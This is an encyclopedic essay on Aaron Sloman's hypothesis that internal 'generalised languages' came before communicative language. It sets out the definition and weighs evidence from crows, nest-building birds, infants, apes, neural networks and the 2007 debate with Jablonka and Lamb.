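# Aaron Sloman's hypothesis that internal languages came before communication

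## What Sloman means by a generalised language

Aaron Sloman (born 1936) is a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher who held chairs at the universities of Sussex and Birmingham. Jackie Chappell is a biologist at Birmingham who has worked with Sloman on the evolution of intelligence. They argue that animals evolved internal languages, used for perceiving, wanting, planning and reasoning, before any species had a language for communicating, and that internal languages also develop in each child before speech or sign.

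Both theses use the word "language" in a broad sense. Sloman calls any form of representation, inside a head or outside it, a generalised language (GL) if it has structural variability, compositional semantics and manipulability. Roughly, its expressions can differ in structure, the meaning of a whole comes from its parts, and a user can rework the expressions to predict, plan or infer. English, British Sign Language, street maps and circuit diagrams are all GLs. An internal language is a GL that an animal, person or machine uses within itself and not to communicate. The two theses have to be tested against evidence about animals and infants, but how much follows from them if they are true depends on the definition of a GL.

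### From diagrams to "g-language"

The idea is much older than the term. In *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, Sloman (1971) disagreed with the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted a program to decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. He thought this was too narrow, because people also reason soundly with diagrams.

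In one of Sloman's examples, one drawing shows circle A inside circle B, and another shows circle B wholly apart from circle C. A stands for the men in a room, B for the students and C for the redheads. Whether each drawing fits the room depends on who is in it. But if both fit, then a third drawing, with A and C apart, must also fit, whoever is in the room. In another example, a string over a pulley joins two rigid levers on central pivots. An arrow showing which way one lever moves determines which way the other must move.

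Sloman used such cases to generalise the notion of valid inference. A step from representations R1, R2, ... Rn to a representation Rc is valid if their structure and the rules for interpreting them guarantee that Rc represents anything that R1 to Rn all represent. The logician's validity is a special case, in which the representations are sentences and true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Sloman conjectured that much intelligent behaviour, in animals as well as humans, involves valid steps of this wider kind. Sloman added that the argument holds whether the reasoner moves the parts of a diagram on paper or in the mind.

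Much of the doctrine was in place by 1971, though in different terms. Sloman then called maps and diagrams "non-linguistic", and put "language" in quotation marks when applying the word to maps. He dropped the quotation marks later in the decade. In *What about their internal languages?*, a commentary on articles about the minds of apes and other animals, Sloman (1978) drew on work about planning, skill learning and computer vision. The title of his conference paper *The primacy of non-communicative language* (1979) states the thesis. Sloman and Chappell (2007) introduced the term "g-language" in *Computational cognitive epigenetics*, a short commentary on a book about evolution. Sloman uses "GL" in lecture slides on the subject.

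Sloman does not claim that the idea is original, and he credits Kenneth Craik and Bruce Bridgeman with similar ones. Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in the 1940s that an organism can carry a small-scale model of the outside world in its head and try out actions on the model before acting. Bridgeman, an American psychologist, later proposed that speech uses mechanisms that first served to make and carry out plans.

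### The core properties

Structural variability is the capacity to form expressions that differ in their parts, arrangement and complexity. The phrase "the brother of the wife of Tom", which Sloman used in 1971, contains a smaller phrase of the same form, and a speaker can add more, as in "the brother of the wife of the doctor of Tom". A railway map can likewise gain a town or a branch line. A fuel gauge lacks structural variability because, although it has many readings, it is always one needle on one dial.

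In a language with compositional semantics, the parts of an expression and the way they are combined determine what the whole means. Sloman distinguished two ways this can work. In a "Fregean" system, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, the parts combine by applying functions to arguments. In "the brother of the wife of Tom", "the wife of" applies to Tom and picks out a woman, then "the brother of" applies to her and picks out a man. The structure of the phrase matches the steps for finding the man, but nothing in it has to resemble him or his family. In an "analogical" system, properties of the parts and relations between them represent properties and relations in the thing represented. For example, a dot's position between two others on a map represents a town's position between two others. The correspondence can be complicated. In a drawing of a room, a mark placed above another may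 represent something higher up or further away, depending on whether the marks belong to a wall or a floor. Sloman classed predicate calculus as purely Fregean, natural languages as largely Fregean, and maps, pictures and scale models as largely analogical, and he accepted that some devices are neither.

Manipulability is the capacity of a representation to be altered, extended or recombined in order to predict, plan or infer. For example, one pair of lines in a sketch might stand for a ditch and another for a movable plank. A person can imagine sliding and turning the plank until it lies across the ditch, and that movement is a plan. Similarly, two points might stand for a dog and some food, with a line between them for a fence. A person can bend a path from dog to food sideways until it no longer crosses the fence, and the path is then a route. According to Sloman, this works because small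 changes in an analogical representation tend to correspond to small changes in the world, and because limits on what can happen carry over as limits on what one does to the drawing. Planks do not stretch, so one never stretches the lines that represent them, and many impossible plans are never considered. In a verbal description, a small change such as adding "not" or swapping a name may correspond to a change of any size in the situation.

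Sloman's slides are not consistent about the list, which sometimes has three core features and sometimes four. The arguments need the three just described.

### Meaning, context and goals

The usual statement of compositional semantics is an equation. Write S(E) for the meaning of an expression E, and let F be an operator that forms a complex expression from X, Y and Z. Then

S(F(X,Y,Z)) = S(F)(S(X),S(Y),S(Z))

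The meaning of the whole expression is the result of applying the meaning of the operator to the meanings of the parts. For the expression sum(33,66,99), S(sum) is the operation of addition, and the meanings of the three numerals are the numbers thirty-three, sixty-six and ninety-nine. Applying addition to those numbers gives 198, regardless of who wrote the expression or why.

Sloman thinks that most representations in use are unlike this, and adds two things to every term, the context C and the goals G of whoever is using the expression:

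S(F(X,Y,Z)) = S(F,C,G)(S(X,C,G),S(Y,C,G),S(Z,C,G))

Suppose people are trying to keep a tarpaulin on the ground in a wind, and one of them suggests, "Put a pile of stones on each corner." The operator is "put ... on ..." and its arguments are "a pile of stones" and "each corner". A pile here is enough stones to hold the sheet down, which depends on the weight of the stones and the strength of the wind (C) and on the purpose, which is to stop the sheet blowing away (G). "Corner" means a patch of cloth big enough for the pile, near the geometrical point where two edges meet, because a pile cannot rest on the point itself. If the wind gets stronger, the value of S(a pile of stones,C,G) changes although the words do not. The value also changes if the purpose is only to mark the corners so that people do not trip, in which case a couple of pebbles is enough.

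By one standard definition, this is no longer compositionality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, a system is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its syntax and the meanings of its simple parts, so the meaning of a sentence cannot depend directly on the context or the speaker's intentions. This definition seems to exclude Sloman's C and G.

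The conflict is smaller than it looks. We can treat the meaning of "pile" as the whole rule that takes a context and a goal and returns a size of heap, and treat the other parts the same way. The meaning of the instruction is then also a rule, from contexts and goals to actions, and the rules for its parts fix it completely. The standard principle therefore still holds, but for these rules rather than for the particular actions they produce. The revision does lose some of its power to exclude, because if the meaning of a part may shift in any way between situations, a theorist can explain every reading afterwards by appealing to context. The revised equation has content only when combined with a separate account of how "pile" varies with wind and purpose. Such an account is easy to sketch for the tarpaulin, but would be much harder to give for a symbol in a crow's brain.

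### Maps, image features and impossible objects

Maps and diagrams count as generalised languages because they have all the core properties, even though they are not made of words. Sloman's notion therefore differs from Jerry Fodor's language of thought, whose symbols are sentence-like. But not every store of information qualifies. Sloman excludes a bare array of image features, for example.

Such an array might record, for each point of an image, how bright it is and whether an edge runs through it. Its contents vary, but the cells and their arrangement are always the same. The entries alone don't describe the scene, since an edge in the image could be the inside corner of a room or the outside corner of a box. To find out which, a visual system has to group entries into lines and junctions, consider what each of these could stand for in three dimensions, and search for a set of interpretations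 that fit together. Sloman credits this view of vision to Max Clowes, who introduced him to AI in 1969 and treated images as having a syntax and scenes as supplying the semantics. The same object can therefore be a GL for one user and not for another, as when a traveller uses a street map as roads and junctions but a scanner stores it as a grid of dots.

Sloman uses pictures of impossible objects to argue that, even if representations in the head can be map-like, seeing a thing does not consist in building a copy of it in the brain with the same structure. *Biologically Evolved Forms of Compositionality* (Sloman, 2018) discusses drawings of nine blocks based on a picture that the artist Oscar Reutersvärd made before the better-known Penrose triangle. Any two neighbouring blocks look ordinary, with one further away, higher, or more to the left than the other, but the relations contradict each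 other when combined. In a simplified case, block A is further than B, B is further than C, and C is further than A. "Further than" is transitive, so A must be further than C. It is also antisymmetric, so A and C cannot each be further than the other.

No object has that structure, so no brain can contain a copy of one. Yet people who look at the picture see solid blocks at various distances. What they construct must therefore have parts that carry information about depth and position and that can conflict, as the sentences of an inconsistent story can. Sloman also notes that some young children do not see the impossibilities that are obvious to older people, as one would expect if perceiving the separate relations and combining them are different abilities.

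Copying only the flat drawing, which is a possible object, would leave out the depth, and without depth there is nothing impossible to see. A defender of copying could better answer that the viewer makes several small copies, one for each consistent group of blocks. But something would still have to represent how the groups relate to each other, and this is the composition of parts that Sloman was arguing for. The argument refutes only the view that seeing consists in a complete structural copy. It leaves room for representations that share some structure with the scene, as Sloman's own analogical representations do. In 1971 Sloman counted it as an advantage of pictures that impossible ones are rarer than impossible descriptions such as "the largest prime number", because a search among pictures will waste less time on things that cannot exist.

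### The private-language objection

The best-known objection to languages inside a single head comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* of 1953. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs, where nobody else could learn what "S" means. The diarist can check an entry only against the impression that this is the same sensation again, so whatever seems right is right. There is then no difference between correct and incorrect use of the sign, and a sign without that difference has no meaning. Many readers have concluded that meaning needs a community of users who can correct one another. Animals and infants with internal languages have no such community for those languages.

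Sloman replies by pointing to virtual machines. A virtual machine exists because programs are running, and its parts are not pieces of hardware. A chess program contains threats and planned moves; an email system, one of the examples in Sloman's 2018 talk, contains messages and inboxes. No one would find these by taking the computer apart, but they have effects, and engineers understand how. Inside such machines, programs build symbols, store them, compare them and act on the results, often without displaying the symbols to anyone. If ordinary computers do this every day, no philosophical argument can show that it is impossible. Sloman describes an earlier book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), as mainly about the significance of virtual machinery. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman defended the stronger claim that suitably programmed computers can manipulate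 symbols that they themselves understand, and dismissed the question of whether they "really" understand as a matter of definition.

The reply answers part of the objection. Wittgenstein argued against a language that nobody else could understand even in principle. The symbols in a running program are hidden only in practice, since a programmer with the right tools can inspect them. The same is presumably true of an animal's internal language, which neuroscientists could decipher if their methods were good enough. So a GL in the head is not private in Wittgenstein's sense.

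The question about mistakes is harder. When a program misuses a symbol, it violates a standard set by programmers, who share a public language. A crow has no programmer, but its dealings with the world might supply a standard instead. If it represents a gap as narrower than it is, the stick falls in. This distinguishes seeming right from being right without any community. It does not settle what each symbol means, because the failure could come from how the crow represented the gap, how it represented the stick, or how it combined the two. Virtual machines show that symbols can be used without communication, but not what gives symbols their meaning when nobody designed them. In 1971 Sloman listed as a deep and difficult problem whether learning the consequences of semantic rules requires social interaction. He remarked that the problem arises for words as much as for diagrams, which is fair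 but does not solve it.

### Whether the definition is too broad

Some of Sloman's formulations are very broad. In the 2018 talk, Sloman explained compositionality as the systematic dependence of a complex structure's properties on the properties and relations of its components, and gave Lego bricks and Meccano among the examples. A Lego tower is still not a language, because a language must have semantics and the tower does not represent anything. The requirement of manipulability also excludes DNA. Its sequences vary in structure and cells read their parts in combination, but a cell does not rearrange its DNA to find out what effect the change would have.

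The map-like cases, which qualify because they share structure with what they represent, raise a further worry. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, argues that philosophers can understand structural representation in several ways, and that on each of them it is unclear whether the notion can serve the purposes recent philosophers have for it, such as keeping the concept of representation from becoming trivial. Sloman's account is somewhat exposed to the same doubt because he lets the correspondence be complex and dependent on context. Manipulability is again the best protection, because it concerns what the user does with the representation as well as what the representation resembles.

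Students of language have often wanted stricter tests of what counts as a language. The chapter *Topic One Defining Language*, in the collection *The Signifying Animal*, describes imaginary octopus-like visitors who take turns displaying coloured patterns, and discusses what would show that the displays are a language. The signals need not be discrete, so a map's continuous lines would not disqualify it. But the chapter also includes a "reciprocality criterion", which concerns whether the same organisms can produce the signals and naturally applies to exchanges between individuals. An internal language could satisfy it only trivially, with one animal as both producer and user.

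Sloman loses little by rejecting such tests, because a definition that required communication would automatically make it false that language began without it. The more serious difficulty is that his claim about evolution may be true but less surprising than it sounds. Many people who would never say that a squirrel has a language would readily agree that it has structured internal representations it can use in planning, and a GL may be no more than that. Sloman suggested in 1971 that the generality of Fregean systems may account for the extraordinary richness of human thought. An ordinary map can show that the bridge is closed, or that the ferry has stopped, but it needs an added symbol of the kind sentences have to show that one or the other is true without showing which. An animal whose internal representations were all like the map would have GLs by Sloman's definition but would lack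 much of what people can express in speech. Showing that animals have internal representations would therefore not be enough to show that anything closer to speech came first. One would also need evidence about what those representations can express.

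## The argument that internal languages came first, and the evidence for it

Sloman has two arguments for the priority of internal languages. The argument from competence starts from what animals and young children can do without speech:

1. Some animals and pre-verbal children cope with situations that are new to them and that vary in structure.
2. Ready-made responses, whether inherited or learned, cannot cover all these situations.
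3. So these animals and children must build representations of each situation and of what they could do in it, and the representations must be GLs.
4. They have no communicative language of comparable richness.
5. So they have GLs that they did not get from a communicative language.

The argument from prerequisites starts from what anybody needs in order to acquire speech:

1. To learn or understand a communicative language, a person must represent what they hear or see and connect it with what it is about.
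2. Someone learning a first language cannot use a communicative language to do this.
3. So some internal means of representation must come before the first communicative language.

In the argument from competence, Sloman and Chappell take the design stance, which means explaining a behaviour by asking what information processing a system would need to produce it. The hardest step is from premise 2 to premise 3, because an animal that cannot rely on a stock of responses must use something else, but that need not have all the core properties of a GL.

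### What has to come before speech

Sloman aims the argument from prerequisites at a view he attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969), that people first used language to talk to each other and later learned to talk silently to themselves. Dennett told a story of this kind in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), in which one of our ancestors asks aloud for help when nobody is near, hears the question, and answers it. Talking to oneself proves useful, and in time people do it silently.

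Sloman objects that the ancestor in such a story already wants something, recognises an obstacle, and expects others to be able to help, and that the others must interpret the noise. None of this can be internalised speech, because there is no speech yet to internalise. This is a good objection to the view that all internal representation comes from speech, but Dennett's story does not require that view. One can accept that the ancestor's brain represented food, obstacles and companions, and still say that thinking in connected, sentence-like steps came from talking. To refute this weaker view, Sloman would have to show that the earlier representations were already rich and compositional.

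The argument from prerequisites does not show that rich internal representations must exist before any language is learned. A dog that learns to fetch its lead at the word "walk" must recognise the sound and connect it with going out, but its representations of the sound and the outing need not have parts. A child needs representations with parts to understand "the dog chased the cat", because the same words in another order describe a different event, but it need not have them when it starts learning. It could learn single words using simple representations, use those words to group things in new ways, and so become able to represent more and learn harder constructions. Some internal representation would come before each new piece of language, as Sloman requires, but much of the richness would come from speech.

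The philosopher McGinn, in *Communication and Language*, makes a parallel argument for a stronger conclusion. McGinn reasons that communication transfers a thought from speaker to hearer, so the thought must share the form of the speech that conveys it. He adds that a person who says "It's raining" must first intend to say those words, so the words are in the mind before they are spoken. The point about intentions is true of each utterance but does not establish the order of learning, since a child may have acquired the words by hearing other people use them. The point about form is doubtful, because a person can look at a map and give a stranger directions in sentences, although the map has no nouns or verbs.

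*Early-emerging combinatorial thought*, by Barbara Pomiechowska and colleagues (2024), provides some direct evidence about how early children can combine concepts. The researchers taught 12-month-olds two invented words, one for a single item and one for a pair. They then showed each infant four sets of objects, such as one duck, two ducks, one ball and two balls, and spoke a phrase such as "padu duck", where "padu" meant two. The infants looked more at the pair of ducks. They could not yet talk and understood only a handful of words, so they had probably not learned to combine number with kind by practising speech. This supports Sloman against the step-by-step account, but only modestly, because the infants combined just two concepts and the experimenters prompted them with words.

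### Betty's wire

The argument from competence depends on cases in which an animal does something new. The best-known case is that of Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes an experiment in which Betty and a male chose between a hooked and a straight wire to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

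The experimenters, one of whom was Sloman's collaborator Chappell, then ran 17 trials with only a straight piece of garden wire. They excluded seven because a bird dropped the wire into the pipe and could not get it back. In the other ten, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with the wire straight. Betty nearly always tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds. To bend it, she wedged one end in sticky tape or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. Her only known experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe-cleaners a year earlier, and she had used hooks but never seen one being bent.

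This looked like an invention for over a decade, until Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) described similar behaviour with plant stems in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*. They gave 18 wild-caught birds the materials to make hooked tools in field aviaries. The birds made 85 tools, and ten birds deliberately bent the shafts of some or all of theirs. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill, but one wedged sticks upright in holes and pulled the shaft sideways, much as Betty had done. Betty was caught in the wild as a juvenile, so she may have been using a routine that her species already has, with more dramatic results because wire bends more easily than a stem.

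Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that Betty understood the task. They note that a control in which the wire did not need bending would have been more informative. Some later evidence supports the view that she did understand it. Weir and Kacelnik (2006), in *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, gave her aluminium strips that sometimes had to be straightened, and she made the right change on four of five trials that required it. When a strip needed straightening, a fixed habit of bending anything pliable would have made its shape worse. But she developed her techniques over several trials, so learning may have contributed. Rutz and colleagues think rooks now provide the more compelling case, because captive rooks have also bent wire into hooks and nobody has seen wild rooks use foraging tools.

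Betty's case therefore supports premise 1 less than it once seemed to. It also shows that premise 2 is hard to test, because a "ready-made response" can be a flexible routine that an animal adjusts to the material and the result. For example, a bird could handle many different wires with one routine of bending the wire, trying it and bending it again.

Even a clear case of invention would not show what the bird represents. *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template* (2024) describes an experiment in which eight New Caledonian crows learned that either large or small pieces of card earned a reward. When given only big sheets to tear, six of the eight made larger pieces after training with large ones and smaller pieces after training with small ones. No model was in view, and rewards during the test were random, so the birds were apparently working from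 memory, with an internal representation guiding what they made. But the remembered size could be a single quantity, which is not a GL.

According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, children up to the age of five fail to bend a wire into a hook, and most succeed only at eight. Five-year-olds speak fluently, so speech does not by itself bring the skill. They also plainly have structured representations, so an animal's failure to make a hook does not show that it lacks them.

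### Nests and simple rules

Nest building also seems to support Sloman's hypothesis. A bird that builds with twigs never encounters the same half-finished nest twice, and each twig differs in length, curve and forks. Sloman argues that the bird must perceive how the pieces fit together and work out where the next one could go. He holds that this requires representations whose structure varies with that of the nest.

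The rival explanation is that the bird needs no mental picture of the nest, because the current state of the structure triggers each next action. Biologists who study insects call this "stigmergy". *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* (2022) gives the example of a mud wasp that caps its nest tunnel with a funnel. When the biologist Andrew Smith made a hole in a finished funnel in the 1970s, the wasp built a second funnel over the hole. The hole resembled the opening where a wasp normally starts a funnel, and the wasp responded to it without regard to the rest of the nest.

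Some birds' nests may have a similar explanation. Long-tailed tits build a closed ball from feathers and thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spiderweb. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The acheulean handaxe*, attribute the ball to a chain of stimuli and responses that combines innate instructions with individual learning. The bird needs a few repeated actions and some local insight, but not necessarily an overall plan or an image of the finished nest. This challenges premise 2, because a small set of rules can produce an unlimited variety of nests when the twigs and branches vary.

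Other birds do not fit the simplest rules. Walsh, Hansell and colleagues (2013), in *Are elaborate bird nests built using simple rules?*, found that male southern masked weavers went back to work on apparently complete nests, even after starting new ones. Neither stigmergy nor a fixed sequence of actions explains that. Experience also changes how birds build. Healy, Tello-Ramos and Hébert (2023), in *Bird nest building*, report that hand-raised village weavers built fairly typical nests, which suggests an inherited basis, but built much neater ones as they went on. Lehtonen, Helanterä and colleagues (2023), in *The role of cognition in nesting*, report that zebra finches that have worked with stiff and flexible string come to prefer the stiff kind, because they need fewer pieces of it to build a nest. *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* (2025) concludes that some birds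 connect their building decisions with whether they raised live young.

These findings count against pure instinct, but learning is not the same as having a GL. A finch that prefers stiff string may have changed only the value it attaches to one material. Lauren Guillette, who studies nest building at the University of Alberta, argues in Bay Nature's *The intelligence of bird nests* that even a bird that inherits a template of the nest needs cognition to compare what it has built with its goal. If the bird compares the arrangement of parts and uses the result to choose its next action, Sloman is close to right. If it checks one feature at a time, such as whether a gap remains, a list of rules may be enough. Experimenters could separate these possibilities by damaging nests in ways that call for different repairs depending on the overall structure. The same uncertainty applies to honeybees,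 which adjust their cells to join separate pieces of comb and to curve around obstacles. Lehtonen and colleagues say that only further experiments can show whether the bees anticipate a result or follow simpler heuristics.

### Infants who help, and infants who eliminate

As evidence from young children, Sloman cites experiments on helping by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), they tested 24 children aged 18 months on ten tasks. In one, an adult dropped a clothes peg and reached for it. In another, the adult walked into a closed cabinet with both hands full of magazines. In control versions, the adult showed no sign of needing help. For example, the adult threw the peg down on purpose. On six of the ten tasks, children helped more often when the adult needed help than in the control version, and 22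 of the 24 helped at least once.

A child who opens the cabinet seems to represent another person's goal, a state of the room that does not yet exist, and an action that would bring it about. A gauge reading represents much less. Handing over a dropped peg might be a routine from games at home, but opening the cabinet is harder to explain that way. Children of 18 months are not fully pre-verbal, however, since many say some words and understand more. Evidence from younger infants would help Sloman more because they have less language, although that evidence is weaker. In a follow-up with 14-month-olds, Warneken and Tomasello found that the infants helped when an adult reached for something, but not reliably in more complicated situations.

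Experiments on reasoning by elimination test whether infants and animals can represent "one or the other", which ordinary maps cannot. This ability seems necessary for the disjunctive syllogism, the form of inference in "It is in A or B; it is not in A; so it is in B". If they reason like this, their internal languages have some of the expressive power of speech.

Someone who looks in B after seeing that A is empty may simply be avoiding A, so the choice does not prove that they reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B". Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, found that 23-month-olds pass this simple test. They then used four cups in two pairs, with one sticker hidden in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has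 only an even chance of containing one. A child who only avoids the empty cup will choose the certain one about a third of the time. Children aged three to five chose it reliably, but those aged two and a half did not.

Other researchers find signs of reasoning by elimination much earlier. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects with identical tops. Behind a screen, a cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible, and then the other object came into view. The infants looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) reported that monkeys can carry out the whole disjunctive syllogism in a food-choice task.

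Carey (2023) is not persuaded by such results. In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, she argues that there is no good evidence for the disjunctive syllogism without language, and that animals and prelinguistic children probably do not make logical inferences. She was answering *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, 2023), which conjectured that the several features of a language of thought occur together even in creatures without speech. In the experiment with the cup, an infant might track two objects and, when one appears, take the hidden one to be the other, without needing "or" or "not". Work by Brian Leahy, Carey and others (2022) suggests that many three-year-olds facing two possibilities imagine one and treat it as a fact, which would also let a child act sensibly without representing the two as alternatives.

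Carey's conclusion limits what the argument from competence can show, but it does not refute Sloman, because a GL need not have logical connectives. The infant evidence makes a good case that infants have structured representations of objects, goals and actions, but whether they have anything with the logical resources of speech is still disputed.

### From crows to human ancestors

If crows have GLs, then GLs can arise without speech, but that would not show that they did so in the line that led to humans. The lines leading to birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and crows probably evolved their intelligence independently.

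Our closer relatives are better evidence, since a capacity that all the great apes share probably existed in their common ancestor. Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018), in *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, gave a wire task to five captive orangutans, which use tools but do not habitually make hooks. Two bent hooks spontaneously, and four unbent wire from their first trial. In Warneken and Tomasello's study, three young chimpanzees helped an adult who was reaching for something. But Weir and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which chimpanzees repeatedly failed to unbend piping to get an apple unless someone coached them. Five orangutans and three chimpanzees are also a small sample for inferring what an ancestor could do, and two species can behave similarly without having inherited the same kind of representation.

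Premise 4 also needs care. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported in *Science* that bonobos combine their calls in four compositional ways, and that in three of these one call modifies the meaning of the other. If the common ancestor of bonobos and humans did something similar, communication already had a little compositional structure before speech. This does not overturn the premise, which is only that the animals lack a communicative language of comparable richness. No known combination of calls could describe how to open a cabinet for someone with full hands. But internal and communicative languages may have developed together, each adding to the other.

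### The missing working model

Sloman admits that he has no working model of the internal languages he describes. This matters because the design stance concerns what a working system would need. Without a machine that uses a GL to build nests or bend wire, the case for premise 3 depends on showing that other mechanisms would fail. In 2016 Sloman said that one family of these, mechanisms that handle only numerical vectors, often cannot support structural variability. A numerical vector is an ordered list of numbers, and artificial neural networks compute with such lists. A list of fixed length can hold different numbers, but its positions stay the same.

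The word "often" matters, because the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had shown in 1990 how vectors can hold structure. Give one vector to each thing and another to each role it can play, and represent "the dog chased the cat" as

v = dog ⊗ chaser + cat ⊗ chased

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, producing a grid, and v is the sum of the two grids. Swapping the dog and the cat gives a different v. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying v by "chaser" gives back exactly the vector for the dog. So vectors can support structural variability, but nesting structures makes the grids grow quickly unless the system tolerates some error.

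Researchers know much more than they did in 2016 about the separate question of whether networks learn to use them in such ways. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features inside the model represented Texas, which the question did not mention, and the model used them to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. Changing one part changed the result in the way that part's meaning would predict, as compositional semantics requires.

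This is strong evidence against a general doubt about vectors, but it does not support Sloman's claim that internal languages came first. The model learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its history, if anything, resembles the one Sloman attributes to Dennett, in which public language came first and internal structure followed.

A network that learns to act without learning to talk is a closer comparison with a crow. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, a system that learns to predict the results of its actions and improves its behaviour by practising on imagined sequences of events. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task with many steps, without human examples. Its representations have something like manipulability, since it runs them forward to predict what would happen. But its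 success does not show whether they are compositional.

Systems that perform equally well can be organised very differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. In a network evolved through people's choices among pictures, changing a single connection could open the skull's mouth and leave the rest intact, whereas in one trained by the standard method, such changes distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. An observer who saw only the finished skulls could not have told the networks apart. Someone watching a crow or an infant has much the same problem, because they see only its behaviour.

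Testing premise 3 therefore requires examining a system's internal representations. If networks like Dreamer turn out to form compositional representations on their own, Sloman's doubt about vectors was misplaced, but his claim that flexible action needs GLs gains support. If they plan and act just as well without such representations, that claim is false, at least for the tasks they can do.

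## The 2007 commentary and the dispute over what counts as a symbol

The term "g-language" first appeared in print in a discussion of heredity. In *Evolution in Four Dimensions* (2005), the biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb argue that organisms pass on variation in four ways. The most familiar is through genes. In epigenetic inheritance, cells also pass on chemical marks and other states that affect how they use their genes. Animals learn habits from each other, such as what to eat, and humans pass on information in symbols, above all in language. Jablonka and Lamb argue that all four contribute to evolution and that a change in one can affect the others. In December 2007 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a summary of the book with commentaries by other researchers, including Sloman and Chappell, and a reply.

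### Routes from genome to behaviour

Sloman and Chappell complain that Jablonka and Lamb take the design stance towards molecules and genes but not towards behaviour and symbols. They say the book therefore refers only implicitly to the abilities that came before language, both in evolution and in each child.

Sloman and Chappell also suggest that much of what animals inherit is a set of metacompetences, which are abilities to acquire new abilities. An animal may use earlier metacompetences to acquire later ones. This proposal falls between two common views of how genes contribute to intelligence. One is that animals inherit many modules, each specialised for a task such as recognising faces. The other is that they inherit a few general learning mechanisms and learn the rest from experience.

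Their figure shows several routes from genome to behaviour. On the shortest, genes shape the body and nervous system so that the animal responds in a certain way without learning, as in a reflex. On a longer route, genes produce a competence that the animal can use in many behaviours. On the longest routes, genes produce a metacompetence, which lets the animal gain new competences or further metacompetences by interacting with its surroundings. For example, a child who has learned to talk can learn to read, and then can learn chemistry from a book. Genes contribute at every stage, but two children with the same genes will end up with very different abilities if one never sees a book.

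The figure classifies routes but does not describe their mechanisms. Almost any mixture of inheritance and learning fits it, so no single observation could refute it. It is more useful as a guide to what experiments need to distinguish. The hand-raised village weavers, for example, seem to have an inherited competence that experience refines. That rules out some routes for weavers, but leaves open whether a GL plays any part in the others.

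### Genetic assimilation

Sloman and Chappell also borrow the idea of genetic assimilation from the book to explain how internal languages could have grown richer. In this process, a trait first develops only in response to something in the environment, but after selection over generations it develops without that stimulus. The British biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated this in the 1950s. He exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some of the adults to lack a small vein in the wing, and bred from those flies. After a number of generations, some flies lacked the vein even without the heat.

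Learned behaviour could change in the same way. Suppose the animals in a population can learn a sequence of at most four actions, and those that learn it fastest leave the most offspring. Selection may eventually make one of the actions innate. The animals then have only three to learn, so they can add a new one, and the sequence grows to five although their capacity for learning has not changed. Jablonka and Lamb call this the "assimilate-stretch" principle.

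Sloman and Chappell suggest that useful constructs of a g-language could also become assimilated, and then become building blocks for new abilities. For example, if many generations of animals had to learn to represent one thing as resting on another, selection could favour those that needed less experience to do so. Their descendants would acquire this construct with little learning and could use it to learn about more complicated structures, such as a platform of twigs.

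In *Bridging the gap*, their reply to the commentaries, Jablonka and Lamb (2007) apply the same principle to public language. A community's language is part of its children's environment and affects which of them do well, so selection may favour genes that make the language easier to learn. Internal constructs are better candidates for assimilation in one respect, because assimilation needs a benefit that stays the same over many generations. Representing the fact that unsupported objects fall is always useful, whereas words can change within a few centuries. But public languages also have some stable features, such as the need to show who did what to whom, and these could be assimilated even if vocabulary could not. Both applications remain conjectures, because nobody can observe how much experience an extinct animal needed to form a representation.

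### Jablonka and Lamb's reply

Jablonka and Lamb agree that capacities of the kind Sloman and Chappell describe had to evolve before human language, that other species and young children show them, and that development probably involves a complex hierarchy of stages. They count planning, imagining, predicting and noticing gaps in one's information among the abilities of intelligent mammals. But they deny that there are "internal symbolic structures", and call g-language a precondition for language.

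Their denial depends on how they define a symbol. They define a sign as a piece of information that a sender transmits to a receiver. A symbol is a sign that refers to something in the world and also to other signs in the same system, according to rules. The word "uncle", for instance, refers to certain men and is tied to "brother", "parent" and "nephew". Symbols therefore need conventions, and Jablonka and Lamb conclude that they evolved in communication. Once people have symbols, they can use them privately, as in an internal monologue.

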